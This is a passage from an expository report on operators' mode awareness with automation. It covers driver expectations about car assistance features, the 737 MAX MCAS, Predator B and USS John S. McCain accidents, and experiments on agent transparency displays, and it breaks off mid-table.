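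Cars are a good test of whether an indicator is enough to keep operators aware. Their dashboards show which functions are on, and most drivers get little or no training in the automation, unlike the airline pilots who missed mode changes.

Pressing a pedal or turning the wheel can switch a component off, but which one depends on the make. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024), in *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, compared the owner's manuals of nine brands, for models from 2021 to 2023. Three of them show how much the rules vary:

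| Driver's action | Tesla Model 3 | Honda HR-V | Volvo XC90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the brake | Speed control and steering switch off | Only speed control switches off | Speed control and steering switch off |
| Turns the wheel | Only steering switches off | Both stay on | Both stay on |
| Holds the accelerator down for a long time | Both stay on | Both stay on | Speed control and steering switch off |

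A driver who is used to the Honda may brake in the Tesla and expect the car to keep helping to steer. The Tesla stops steering when the driver brakes, so if the driver's hands are off the wheel, nobody is steering. A Tesla driver in a Honda may make the opposite mistake and assume that braking has turned off the steering assistance. This is usually less serious because the driver and the car are then both steering.

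### What 838 people expected

The same researchers surveyed 838 drivers online, mostly in the United States and Britain, about what they thought would happen in such cases. Only 229 had used both components. The survey had seven scenarios. In the first three, the car was at Level 2 and the driver took one action in each: braking, turning the wheel, or pressing the accelerator to go above the set speed. In another three, the driver took the same actions at Level 3, where the car does all the driving under certain conditions. In the last, the driver of a Level 3 car received a request to take over.

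For each scenario, people said whether the driver or the car would then mainly control the speed, the distance to other vehicles and the steering. These are the shares who chose the driver:

| Driver's action | Speed, Level 2 | Distance, Level 2 | Steering, Level 2 | Speed, Level 3 | Distance, Level 3 | Steering, Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 87.4% | 84.8% | 76.9% | 82.8% | 74.1% | 51.9% |
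| Turns the wheel | 46.1% | 47.1% | 93.9% | 43.4% | 43.4% | 85.4% |
| Presses the accelerator | 86.4% | 73.0% | 44.4% | 82.3% | 67.3% | 40.8% |

People mostly agreed about the task that the driver's action directly affected, such as speed after braking. They split almost evenly over whether turning the wheel affects speed control and whether pressing the accelerator affects steering. At Level 3 they expected the car to do more, except after a takeover request, when fewer than 10% thought it would keep doing any of the three tasks.

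Braking switched off speed control in all nine brands, so the 87.4% were right. The other 12.6% are more worrying, because they would be relying on speed control when it was off.

Turning the wheel did not switch off speed control in any of the nine, yet 46.1% thought the driver would then control the speed. A driver who believes this could be surprised when the road ahead clears and the car accelerates, much as Degani was on the exit ramp. Although 93.9% expected to take over the steering after turning the wheel, steering assistance switched off in only five of the nine.

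Part of the mismatch may come from the wording. Someone pressing the accelerator is controlling the speed at that moment, even if cruise control will resume afterwards. Kim and colleagues similarly note that lane keeping only assists in most of these cars, so a driver can be doing most of the steering while it is on. Neither point explains the answers about speed after a driver turns the wheel, since that driver has not touched a pedal. But the researchers told participants before the scenarios that some actions turn the automation off. Some participants may have assumed that every action they read about did so, in which case the 46.1% is too high.

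The answers about hands were much more consistent. More than 99% of respondents said they would keep their hands on the wheel after any of the Level 2 actions, even though they disagreed about who would be steering. This makes the disagreement less dangerous and supports teaching drivers their duties, as Germany's role-based scheme does. Respondents agreed less at Level 3, where about 34% would keep their hands off the wheel after braking and 40% after accelerating, compared with 5% after a request to take over.

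### Sixteen drivers in Gothenburg

People answering a survey can't see a dashboard, where an indicator might have corrected many of their expectations. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, observed 16 drivers who could see one. All of them regularly drove cars with adaptive cruise control. Each spent about 45 minutes on a highway in Gothenburg in a modified Volvo XC90, which they could drive manually or at Level 2. On some stretches the car also offered Level 3. A person hidden in the back seat did the driving at Level 3, so the researchers could study the system without building it.

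Halfway through, the researchers changed the display. Interface A kept information to a minimum but showed a large picture of a hand on the wheel at Level 2. Interface B was a redesign meant to explain the driver's responsibilities more clearly, though its hand symbol was smaller. Some drivers started with A and others with B. The researchers counted five kinds of error:

| Error | Times with A | Times with B | Drivers |
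|---|---|---|---|
| Switched Level 2 off by accident | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Tried to start Level 3 where it was unavailable | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| Took hands off the wheel at Level 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Kept hands on the wheel at Level 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Was unsure of the mode after a request to take over | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Kim and colleagues say in one place that four drivers tried to start Level 3, and in another that 15 did. Four is more likely, because Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) analysed the same drives in *Mind Over Matter* and found that only five people took any wrong or unnecessary action.

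The accidental switch-offs happened when drivers touched the brake or pressed the accelerator for too long. They eventually saw on the display that Level 2 was off but did not know why, and some made the same mistake again. A stronger signal might not have helped much. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier road study by Wilson and colleagues in which drivers failed to notice an accidental switch-off that came with both a sound and a visual signal.

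The three drivers who were unsure of the mode had just left Level 3. At least two of them expected the car to return to Level 2, but it switched to manual driving. The confusion occurred only at the first request to take over, so the drivers may have learned the rule quickly.

*Mind Over Matter* sorts the errors differently, counting 37 wrong or unnecessary actions, 25 cases of mode confusion and two failures to do something necessary. Drivers made 31 of these 64 errors with interface A and 33 with interface B. In both failures to act, a driver answered a request to take over by adjusting their hands on the wheel, when they should have pressed two buttons. This was a natural mistake, since 73% of people in the 2024 survey, which let them choose several methods, said they would take over by putting their hands on the wheel, and only 34% said they would press a button.

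Novakazi and colleagues trace most of the errors to drivers' prior beliefs. One driver had read that Level 3 worked well in cities and wanted to try it there. Others thought they could use it anywhere, although the researchers had explained its limits before the drive. Since the errors persisted with a clearer display, the researchers conclude that better displays alone cannot solve the problem.

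The comparison supports this only weakly. Mode confusion occurred 10 times with A and 15 times with B, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 42% of the time if the two displays were equally good. The cases also came from only eight drivers, which makes the comparison less certain. While the car was at Level 2, neither display explained when Level 3 would become available, so drivers who kept pressing the buttons never saw the information that might have stopped them.

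### Inferring beliefs from behaviour

Plum and Shi object that researchers often treat the wrong behaviour as proof of mode confusion and the right behaviour as proof of awareness. In their tree of possible explanations, only one of the branches that end in wrong behaviour involves mode confusion. A driver who takes their hands off the wheel at Level 2 may think the car is at Level 3, or may know they should keep hold of the wheel and neglect to do so, like a driver who answers a text message.

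How much this matters depends on how common each branch is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of drivers are mistaken about the mode. Of these, 80% take their hands off the wheel, compared with 20% of the drivers who know the mode. The share of hands-off drivers who are mistaken is then

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31,

so a researcher who counted them all as confused would be wrong about more than two thirds of them.

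Plum and Shi recommend combining several measures. Suppose the researcher also asks each driver which mode the car is in, and 90% of the mistaken drivers give the wrong answer, compared with 5% of the others. Among drivers who take their hands off and also name the wrong mode, the share who are mistaken rises to

(0.08 × 0.9) / (0.08 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.05) ≈ 0.89.

This assumes that the two measures go wrong independently. Asking can also affect the answer, since the question may prompt a driver to check the dashboard. A car's data recorder can store which function was active but not what the driver believed. Plum and Shi know of no standard measure of mode awareness in driving, and their *Systematic Literature Review on Mode Awareness Definitions and Measures in Automated Driving* (2026) was still in progress in April.

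The objection weakens much of the Gothenburg evidence. In two of the 11 cases where drivers took their hands off the wheel at Level 2, their hands hovered beside it, so these drivers seem more likely to have been testing the car than mistaken about the mode. Drivers are allowed to keep their hands on the wheel at Level 3, and those who do not yet trust the car may prefer to. The drivers who tried to start Level 3 were mistaken about when it was available, but they may have known which mode they were in.

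The best-supported cases come from what drivers said when researchers asked them to talk through their thoughts as they drove. Several said they did not know why Level 2 had switched off or which mode they were in after Level 3. Three of the 16 drivers were unsure after a request to take over. With so few people, the true share among similar drivers could be anywhere from about 4% to 46%.

The objection largely doesn't apply to the 2024 survey because that survey asked people directly what they believed. But those beliefs might change once a driver is in a car and can see the dashboard.

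### Two levels of automation in one car

Feldhütter, Segler and Bengler (2018), in *Does Shifting Between Conditionally and Partially Automated Driving Lead to a Loss of Mode Awareness?*, compared driving that alternated between Level 2 and Level 3 with driving at Level 2 alone, and found that alternating led to a loss of mode awareness and more mode errors. If drivers confuse the two levels, one remedy would be to put only one of them in each car.

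A later experiment by some of the same researchers complicates this result. In *Effect on Mode Awareness When Changing from Conditionally to Partially Automated Driving*, Feldhütter, Härtwig and colleagues (2019) expected habits from Level 3 to carry over into Level 2, and a short spell of manual driving in between to help. They tested this on 45 people in a simulator, using eye tracking and interviews. Drivers did pay less attention to the road at Level 2, but the researchers attributed this to overreliance on a system that had worked very well rather than to a loss of mode awareness.

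Boos, Feldhütter and colleagues (2020), in *Mode Errors and Intentional Violations in Visual Monitoring*, looked for the same distinction in a 60-minute simulator drive with 30 people. Participants monitored the system substantially less at Level 2, and their monitoring got worse the longer it worked reliably. In interviews afterwards, more than half said they had known the car was at Level 2 and that they had to watch it, but had neglected to. They may have misremembered what they knew during the drive, and some may have been reluctant to admit confusion. Even so, a researcher with only the eye-tracking data could easily have mistaken these drivers for confused ones.

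Taking Level 3 out of a car would prevent drivers from confusing it with Level 2, but it would do little to help drivers who know they are at Level 2 and have stopped watching the road. It would also remove the one mode in which drivers are allowed to look away. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, consider strict limits on the number of modes impractical because regulations and manufacturers' strategies vary so widely.

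### Indicators and switching rules

An indicator is most useful when it shows drivers what they have to do. In Gothenburg, drivers took their hands off the wheel at Level 2 four times with the large picture of a hand and seven times with the small symbol. Those numbers are too small to prove anything, but they fit a separate study of Level 2 displays. According to the Gothenburg researchers, *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers' understanding*, by Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues, found that a permanent symbol or text helped people understand that they had to keep their hands on the wheel.

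Some drivers cannot make sense of an indicator, such as a small steering-wheel symbol, because they do not know that their car has the function it represents. Mohammad and colleagues surveyed 1,487 Americans whose cars, according to a catalogue, came with both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard. Of these, 17.1% wrongly believed that their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% that it had no lane keeping. Owners who were correct and confident about their car's functions tended to mention clear feedback in the car, an explanation from the dealer or having used the function.

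Consistent switching rules would ask less of drivers, because knowledge gained in one car would apply in the next. The 2024 survey allows a rough estimate of the benefit. Suppose each respondent drove one of the nine cars, chosen at random. Steering assistance switches off in five of them when the driver turns the wheel, and 93.9% of people expect to take over the steering at that point. The chance that a person's expectation matches the car is

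0.939 × 5/9 + 0.061 × 4/9 ≈ 0.55.

If steering assistance switched off in all nine, the figure would be about 94%. If braking switched everything off, the match for steering after braking would rise from 53% to 77%. These figures treat "the driver mainly steers" as meaning that the assistance is off, so they probably overstate the gain. The most predictable rule is not always the safest. Lane keeping that stays on while the driver steers encourages the driver to remain involved, and switching it off whenever the driver turns the wheel would remove that encouragement.

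Even a consistent rule can surprise drivers. Kim and colleagues propose that all driving functions should switch off after a request to take over, which is what most of their respondents expected. The Gothenburg car already worked this way, and a few drivers were still confused the first time. All nine brands keep speed control on when the driver turns the wheel, but people were split almost evenly over who would then control the speed, so reversing the rule would surprise about as many of them. Drivers most need an indicator in this situation, and it should show both that the driver is now steering and that the car is still controlling the speed.

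## Accidents in which crews did not know what had control

Official investigators have reconstructed four accidents in which the people in charge did not know what was controlling their aircraft or ship. Two were crashes of Boeing 737 MAX airliners, one was the crash of a Predator B drone near Nogales, and one was a collision between the destroyer USS John S. McCain and a tanker. All four also had other causes, such as poor training or a faulty sensor.

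### How MCAS moved the nose down

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and at steep angles they tend to push the nose up further. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The stabiliser's angle, or trim, determines how hard a pilot has to push or pull on the control column to hold the nose steady.

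NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that MCAS trimmed the nose down when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted and a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. The pilot could stop it with thumb switches on the column, but MCAS started again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a high angle, so with a faulty sensor it activated repeatedly. By contrast, Auto-GCAS, whose takeovers fighter pilots accept, returns control for good once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

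Pilots could not easily tell that MCAS was moving the trim. Barshi and colleagues explain that the autopilot, the speed trim system and MCAS could all drive the same electric motor. A wheel beside the pilots' knees turned no matter which system was trimming. The speed trim system often moves the trim in normal manual flight, so a turning wheel was not alarming in itself.

The faulty sensor also set off several alerts. It triggered the captain's stick shaker, which noisily vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It corrupted the captain's airspeed and altitude readings, so messages indicated that the two pilots' instruments showed different values. None of these alerts was about trim. They also began before the pilots retracted the flaps, so the crews were already working on a different problem when MCAS started.

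### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing assumed that crews would readily recognise uncommanded stabiliser movement "regardless of source". It expected them to pull back on the column, trim away the extra force and, if the movement continued, follow the runaway stabiliser procedure, which includes setting two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator, adds in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that Boeing followed official guidance in expecting a response within three seconds. In effect, Boeing assumed that pilots did not need to know which component was acting as long as it was clear what they had to do.

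When Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator, it moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but did not simulate the sensor failure that would have caused the movement. The test pilots therefore had to deal with a moving trim wheel, but not with a stick shaker or conflicting instruments. Boeing's engineers and pilots also discussed repeated activations, but judged them no worse than a single one because they expected pilots to trim out each movement.

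A single response works regardless of what is moving the stabiliser only if pilots recognise the symptom and the aircraft reacts to their actions the same way each time. MCAS met neither condition. A typical runaway stabiliser moves continuously, but MCAS stopped when the pilot trimmed, then paused for five seconds. Pulling back on the column stopped other automatic nose-down trim but not MCAS. Using the thumb switches reset MCAS, so each time a pilot trimmed a little, it could activate again.

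Small shortfalls could add up quickly. At low speed, each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, and the physical limit was 4.2 degrees of nose-down movement. Two activations without any correction could reach that limit. A pilot who reversed only 80% of each full movement would be short by

8 × 0.2 × 2.5 = 4 degrees

after eight activations.

Boeing's assumption that pilots would cope also affected the hardware, because it allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor. Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, which may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours. A "hazardous" rating would have lowered that limit to once in 10 million hours and, in practice, usually required two sensors. KNKT estimated that the sensor failed about once in a million hours, which met the first limit but not the second, although a single failure is a weak basis for an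 estimate.

### Three crews with the same problem

A false angle-of-attack reading activated MCAS on three flights:

| | Lion Air 043 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 28 October 2018 | 29 October 2018 | 10 March 2019 |
| Had the crew been told of MCAS? | No | No | Its existence was public |
| Difference between sensors | About 21° | About 21° | About 59° |
| First use of cutout switches | After 12 activations | Never | After 2 activations |
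| Outcome | Landed safely | 189 people died | 157 people died |

The first two flights used the same aircraft. On flight 043, the stick shaker started at take-off and continued for about 96 minutes. The captain compared the displays, found that his own was wrong and gave control to the first officer. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit then warned them that the aircraft was diving, and the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold back. The captain noticed that the trim was moving by itself and turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he turned it off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

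This captain coped without knowing that MCAS existed. In his safety report he blamed the wrong component, writing that the speed trim system was running in the wrong direction. The mistake did no harm in the air because the cutout switches stopped the motor whichever component was driving it. This is good evidence that a crew can respond correctly to a symptom without knowing its source. However, although the crew responded to the force by pulling back on the column within two or three seconds, KNKT found that they took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to reach the solution.

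The captain's incomplete understanding did further harm after landing. He told the engineer about the disagreeing instruments and a warning light, and recorded both in the aircraft's log. He left out the stick shaker, the uncommanded trim and the cutout switches, which the crew had returned to their normal positions. The engineer flushed the lines that carry air pressure to the instruments and released the aircraft for its next flight.

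### The crew of Lion Air 610

The crew of flight 610 faced the same fault the next morning, without the warning a fuller log might have given them. They treated it mainly as an instrument problem. The captain called for the unreliable airspeed checklist soon after take-off, but the first officer started reading it more than three minutes later. The first officer told air traffic control that they had a "flight control problem". Near the end, the captain said they could not determine their altitude because the instruments all showed different values. Neither pilot identified a runaway stabiliser.

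The captain nevertheless managed the trim for some time. KNKT's timeline lists 21 MCAS activations over about five minutes, which trimmed the nose down for a total of about 96 seconds, while the pilots trimmed it up for about 120. The captain did not mention the repeated trimming to the first officer, who was busy with the checklist, before asking him to take control. In the last minute, the automation trimmed the nose down for about 24 seconds and the first officer trimmed it up for only about 10. He eventually pulled on the column with 103 pounds of force, above the regulatory limit of 75, but could not stop the dive.

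The captain's most useful instruction to the first officer would have been to hold the trim switch until the column felt light, which he could have said without naming a component. Even so, a captain who knew that MCAS was repeatedly trimming the nose down could have described the problem briefly and might have thought of the cutout switches. KNKT believes that knowing about MCAS would have improved the crew's chances.

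Other causes mattered too. An earlier repair had left the replacement sensor misaligned, and nobody caught the error when the sensor was installed. The first officer struggled with checklists and aircraft handling, as he had in training. After the crew reported the problem, air traffic control gave them eight heading changes. The crew did not declare an emergency, which would have given them priority.

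The aircraft also lacked an "AOA DISAGREE" alert, which could have helped explain the other symptoms. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to show this alert when the angle-of-attack sensors differed, but by mistake the software enabled it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air had not chosen. The alert would have directed both the crew and the engineers to the sensors. For the engineers, that would have been more useful than a label showing that MCAS was acting, because MCAS was only responding to the sensor's reading.

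### Knowing about MCAS was not enough

After the first crash, the FAA ordered a fuller description of the runaway-stabiliser procedure and its symptoms, and told pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. Boeing also told airlines about MCAS by name. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 therefore had a chance to learn about MCAS and how to respond to it, though Barshi and colleagues say only that the crew "supposedly" knew about it.

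The flight began similarly. The captain's stick shaker activated, the instruments disagreed, and MCAS trimmed the nose down after the flaps came up. The captain reversed part of the first movement and all of the second, which still left the aircraft out of trim. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and used them. They found the right switches sooner than either Lion Air crew, which suggests the published information helped.

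But the switches also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim, while the nose was still trimmed too far down. The crew tried to trim by hand and reported that it was not working. The engines had remained near take-off power, and at high speed the air pressing on the tail can make the trim wheel very hard to turn. About half a minute before impact, the recorder showed two short electric trim inputs, so the switches were probably back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and the aircraft dived.

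The contrast suggests that knowing about MCAS can help a crew recognise the problem but does not ensure recovery. The Ethiopian crew needed to restore the trim before using the cutout switches, and to control their speed. Boeing's bulletin mentioned only in a note that pilots could use electric trim first. An indicator reading "MCAS trimming" would not have shown them this order.

Comparing these two crashes cannot show how much the name itself helped. The second crew had access to the name and a fuller procedure at about the same time, faced a larger sensor error, and had different training and experience. Investigators also disagreed about that crew's role. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the Ethiopian final report, which gives the probable cause as repeated, uncommanded MCAS inputs due to a false sensor reading. The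 NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing its own comments after Ethiopia left them out of the report. It argued that the crew could still have recovered by managing the trim and engine power properly.

### The Predator B near Nogales

The drone's pilot switched consoles because the first one had locked up. The lever on the second console was in a middle position, which is normal when the console controls the camera but shuts off the fuel when it controls the aircraft, so the engine stopped.

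According to the NTSB, the pilot could see that the drone was losing altitude but did not know why. He shut down the ground station to trigger the drone's lost-link routine, which should have made it climb and fly a set course until the crew regained contact. Without engine power, it could not climb. It sank below the ground station's line of sight, and the crew could not reconnect.

His response would have been reasonable for some faults, such as a console sending bad commands to an aircraft with a working engine. Here it removed his best chance of restarting the engine. The same symptom required different responses depending on its cause. He needed to see that the lever had closed the fuel valve. He already knew that the second console was in control, so a label showing that would have added nothing.

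Following the checklist would have prevented the accident without the pilot having to diagnose anything, because it included matching the levers before switching. The NTSB listed the skipped checklist and the absent instructor as factors, along with repeated console lockups, poor maintenance and weak oversight by the operator, US Customs and Border Protection. Poor awareness alone does not explain the crash, although better awareness after the switch might still have saved the aircraft.

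### The collision of USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017, the McCain was approaching the busy Singapore Strait before dawn. The captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control speed at the same time. He ordered the crew to move speed control to the lee helm, the station beside the helmsman, and leave steering where it was. The crew accidentally moved steering too.

The helmsman turned the wheel, got no response, and reported a loss of steering. The US Navy's investigation found that steering had never failed. The sailor at the next station had control of it without knowing it. When control moved to that station, the rudder returned to the centre. The helmsman had been using a little right rudder to stay on course, so the ship began to drift left.

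The attempt to slow down made the turn worse. The McCain has two propeller shafts, and the crew had not linked the two throttles. The sailor at the lee helm slowed only the left shaft, while the right one continued at its previous speed for more than a minute. The ship turned left into the path of the tanker Alnic MC. The crew regained steering from a station at the back of the ship about three minutes after the helmsman's report, too late to avoid the collision, which killed ten sailors.

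Knowing which station had control would have helped more here than in the other accidents. If the helmsman had known that the station beside him had the steering, he could have told his neighbour to steer or taken control back. A prominent sign at both stations showing which one had the steering would probably have ended the confusion about the rudder, if someone had noticed it. It would not have shown that the two shafts were running at different speeds, so the crew also needed to see what each control was doing.

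The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. Some of the sailors had come temporarily from a cruiser with different steering controls. The crew also failed to follow the emergency procedure for lost steering, which included warning nearby ships. The accidental transfer was possible because the ship was using a backup steering mode that let one station take control without agreement from the crew at the other. The NTSB also found that the design of the touchscreen controls had made such errors more likely.

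### What accident reports can prove

Accident reports are good evidence of how a particular accident happened. A flight recorder can show that MCAS moved the stabiliser and that pulling the column did not stop it. Investigators who know the design can then work out what would have interrupted the sequence of events. For example, MCAS would not have activated again on flight 610 if the flaps had stayed extended. One well-documented case is also enough to disprove a claim that something cannot happen.

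Investigators have more difficulty establishing what pilots believed, because a voice recorder captures only what is said aloud, and pilots under pressure often say little. KNKT could not determine why the captain of flight 610 never mentioned the trim. He may have been too busy, he may not have realised how much he was trimming, or he may have thought the first officer would notice. These explanations call for different remedies.

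Reports also cannot show how much each cause contributed in general. KNKT lists its nine contributing factors in chronological order and says the order does not indicate their importance. To know how dangerous it is when crews do not identify the source, researchers would also need to study crews who did not identify it but landed safely.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 crews experience an unexpected command from the automation, and that 900 of them never learn which component caused it while 100 do. If 1% of each group crash, the first group will have nine crashes and the second will have one. Someone who read only the ten accident reports would find that nine of the crews didn't know the source, although not knowing had made no difference to the risk.

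Flights that land safely rarely get as much attention as accidents. Investigators wrote detailed reports on the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, but nobody writes such reports on drives in which the operator brakes in time. Flight 043 landed safely and was studied closely only because the aircraft crashed the next day. KNKT concluded that the flight had been a serious incident that required an investigation, but the captain's report left out the details that would have made this obvious.

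Boeing gave KNKT a list of 30 flights between 2001 and 2018 on which the stick shaker had activated. The crew returned to the airport on 21 of them, diverted on three, and continued to their destination on five, including flight 043. What the crew did on the remaining flight is unknown. The list suggests that crews can usually manage a stick shaker, but it gives little information about how they cope when the trim is also moving by itself, and it does not record whether they understood the cause.

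### What changed afterwards

Most of the main changes and recommendations after these accidents try to prevent the dangerous command or make it easier to handle:

| Accident | Change or recommendation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | MCAS compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree | Prevent a false command |
| 737 MAX | MCAS acts only once per event, and pilots can overcome it with the column | Limit the command |
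| 737 MAX | The angle-of-attack disagreement alert works on every aircraft | Identify the faulty input |
| 737 MAX | Manuals and simulator training cover MCAS | Explain the component in advance |
| Nogales | The NTSB asked for a design that prevents accidental engine shutdowns | Prevent a false command |
| Nogales | The NTSB asked for clearer warnings, ranked by urgency | Identify the fault |
| McCain | The Navy decided to replace touchscreen throttles with physical ones | Make the controls easier to see and use |
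| McCain | The NTSB asked for computer-assisted steering except in emergencies | Prevent one station from taking control by accident |

The changes to MCAS give pilots less need to identify it during a flight. If they can always overcome it by pulling back on the column, they no longer need to know that it ignores the column. Training still explains what MCAS does, but the redesign did not add a light to show when it is trimming. Leaving out the light is sensible, provided the new limits hold, because MCAS should now act very rarely.

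Some recommendations aim to tell crews more about the source of a problem. The NTSB (2019) sent the FAA seven recommendations about the 737 MAX and the assumptions behind its certification. It asked for standards for diagnostic tools that would make failure indications clearer and show crews what to deal with first. It also wanted manufacturers to consider all the alerts a failure could produce when making assumptions about how pilots will respond. A test of MCAS would then have to include the stick shaker and the conflicting instruments.

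Such tools had a precedent. In 2009, Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic after its airspeed probes became blocked. French investigators found that the series of failure messages had not helped the crew identify the problem quickly or connect it with the right procedure, and recommended studying a dedicated warning for such cases. According to the NTSB's account, European regulators' response was only "partially adequate", and the recommendation was closed in February 2019, about a month before the Ethiopian crash.

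A later US law, passed in December 2022, addresses the competing alerts more directly. It requires Boeing to give 737 MAX aircraft an additional way to check the angle of attack and pilots a way to silence a false stall warning. Silencing the stick shaker would make the trim wheel easier to hear, though it would not identify what is moving the trim.

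## Does more information about components help operators or overload them?

For the crews who faced MCAS, a light showing that it was trimming would have been one more signal among many. Researchers have tested whether such signals are worth the attention they take, mostly by varying how much information people get about an automated agent and measuring how well they decide.

### What the agent is doing, why, and what it expects

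Many of these experiments use a model that Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set out for the US Army in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. It builds on the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, understand it and project what will happen next. The model has a level of information to support each of these:

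1. What the agent is doing, including its current state, goals and plans.
2. Why it is doing it, including the constraints it has taken into account.
3. What it expects to happen, including its chances of success and how uncertain it is.

For the unmanned aircraft that turned left, level 1 might read "turning left to heading 240". Level 2 would add that another aircraft is approaching from the right, and level 3 that the path should be clear in 20 seconds. None of the levels requires the display to name the collision avoidance component, and the operator could respond correctly without seeing that name.

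The reason for an action often indicates which component is acting, since only a few parts of an aircraft respond to traffic, for example. But an operator who knows the reason may still not know how to stop the action. On the 737 MAX, a message that the aircraft was trimming nose-down because of a high angle of attack would have pointed towards MCAS, but the pilots would still have needed to know how to stop it.

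*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) expands the model to cover which tasks the operator and the agent are each responsible for, and adds communication from the operator to the agent. The agent is still a single unit in the model, whatever software it contains.

### Choosing between two plans

Mercado and colleagues (2016) reported the best-known test of the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. They used a simplified version of IMPACT, the station whose operators direct vehicles by calling plays. For each mission, an agent proposed two plans, marking one as preferred, and the participant chose between them. Participants did eight missions with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels.

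The agent's preferred plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. A participant who always accepted the preferred plan would have been right 62.5% of the time.

Participants made better choices as the researchers added levels of information. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, report that with either of the fuller displays, people accepted fewer bad plans and also rejected fewer good ones. The drop in rejected good plans is important because people can catch more bad plans just by rejecting more plans overall. Trust rose with the amount of information, but workload and response time did not.

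This is good evidence that more information need not overload people. The extra information probably helped because it was directly relevant to the choice. An operator who knows from an intelligence report that speed no longer matters can see from the agent's reasons whether it is still trying to save time. But each mission involved only one choice between two plans from one agent, so the result may not hold when a dozen agents give their reasons at once.

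A follow-up study, *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), separated the agent's uncertainty from its other predictions. Accuracy was again highest with the fullest display, and workload again did not rise. Unlike in the earlier study, however, people took significantly longer to respond when they had more to read.

Barnes and colleagues say that trust ratings in the follow-up did not improve significantly when the display showed uncertainty, but according to the 2018 paper, people had more trust in the agent's ability to analyse information. Both could be true if Barnes and colleagues mean overall trust.

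Experiments with a simulated robot that carries supplies for soldiers gave partly similar results. People understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its behaviour better when the display included the robot's own predictions. Adding the robot's uncertainty brought no further benefit. Workload stayed the same regardless of what the display showed.

### When an extra detail did harm

In one series of experiments, a single extra detail could undo the benefit of an explanation. Participants in the first experiment guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while an agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", and a third saw the reason and the age of the information, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour".

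According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, people who saw only the reason for the agent's suggestion chose better routes and were less inclined to accept suggestions uncritically. Those who also saw when the information was reported did about as badly as those who saw no reason, yet they reported more trust in the agent. The time was ambiguous because fog reported an hour ago may have cleared or thickened. The added detail may therefore have been a problem because it was hard to interpret, rather than because there was too much to read.

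In the second experiment, the agent's reasons no longer helped much because participants had information about both routes and could already see the facts behind those reasons. The reasons even seemed to hurt the performance of people who described themselves as prone to complacency.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, studied explanations from several drones at once. They showed people recordings of about 90 seconds in which up to four drones searched an area. When a drone changed its behaviour, an explanation appeared on the map without the viewer asking for it. For example, the explanation might be that there was mist and the drone was flying lower and slower.

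When one drone correctly reported mist, everyone understood what it was doing and why. When two drones reacted at the same time, 64% of the online participants understood both events with brief explanations, compared with 48% with detailed ones. The most common complaint was that things happened too fast. Some people also struggled to match a drone's colour on the map with its entry in the side panel, so even a simple identity label took effort to use.

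The 16-point difference is weak evidence by itself. The researchers analysed answers from 78 online participants spread across five videos, or about 16 per video. With groups of that size, the standard error of the difference is about

√(0.64 × 0.36 / 16 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 16) ≈ 0.17,

which is as large as the difference. Seven people with drone experience also watched all the videos, and they too had more trouble when events coincided.

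Viewers also accepted false reports, which is more worrying. In one video, a drone mistook an object for a person and began to track it, and five of the seven experts believed the drone. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people too ready to agree with the drones. That is plausible, but every video contained some explanation, so the study cannot show how many people would have believed a drone that gave none. The participants also only watched, and could not take control or ask questions.

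### An assistant for four drones

*Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, by Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues, describes a NASA trial in which ten certified drone pilots each supervised four simulated drones mapping a wildfire. Each pilot worked both with and without a software assistant. The assistant gave the mission a risk score from 0 to 100, sent a chat message when the score changed, and recommended a play once the score reached 50. Pilots could type "why" for an explanation.

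The researchers found no significant differences in performance or in ratings of workload, awareness and trust. The averages were very close:

| Measure | With assistant | Without assistant |
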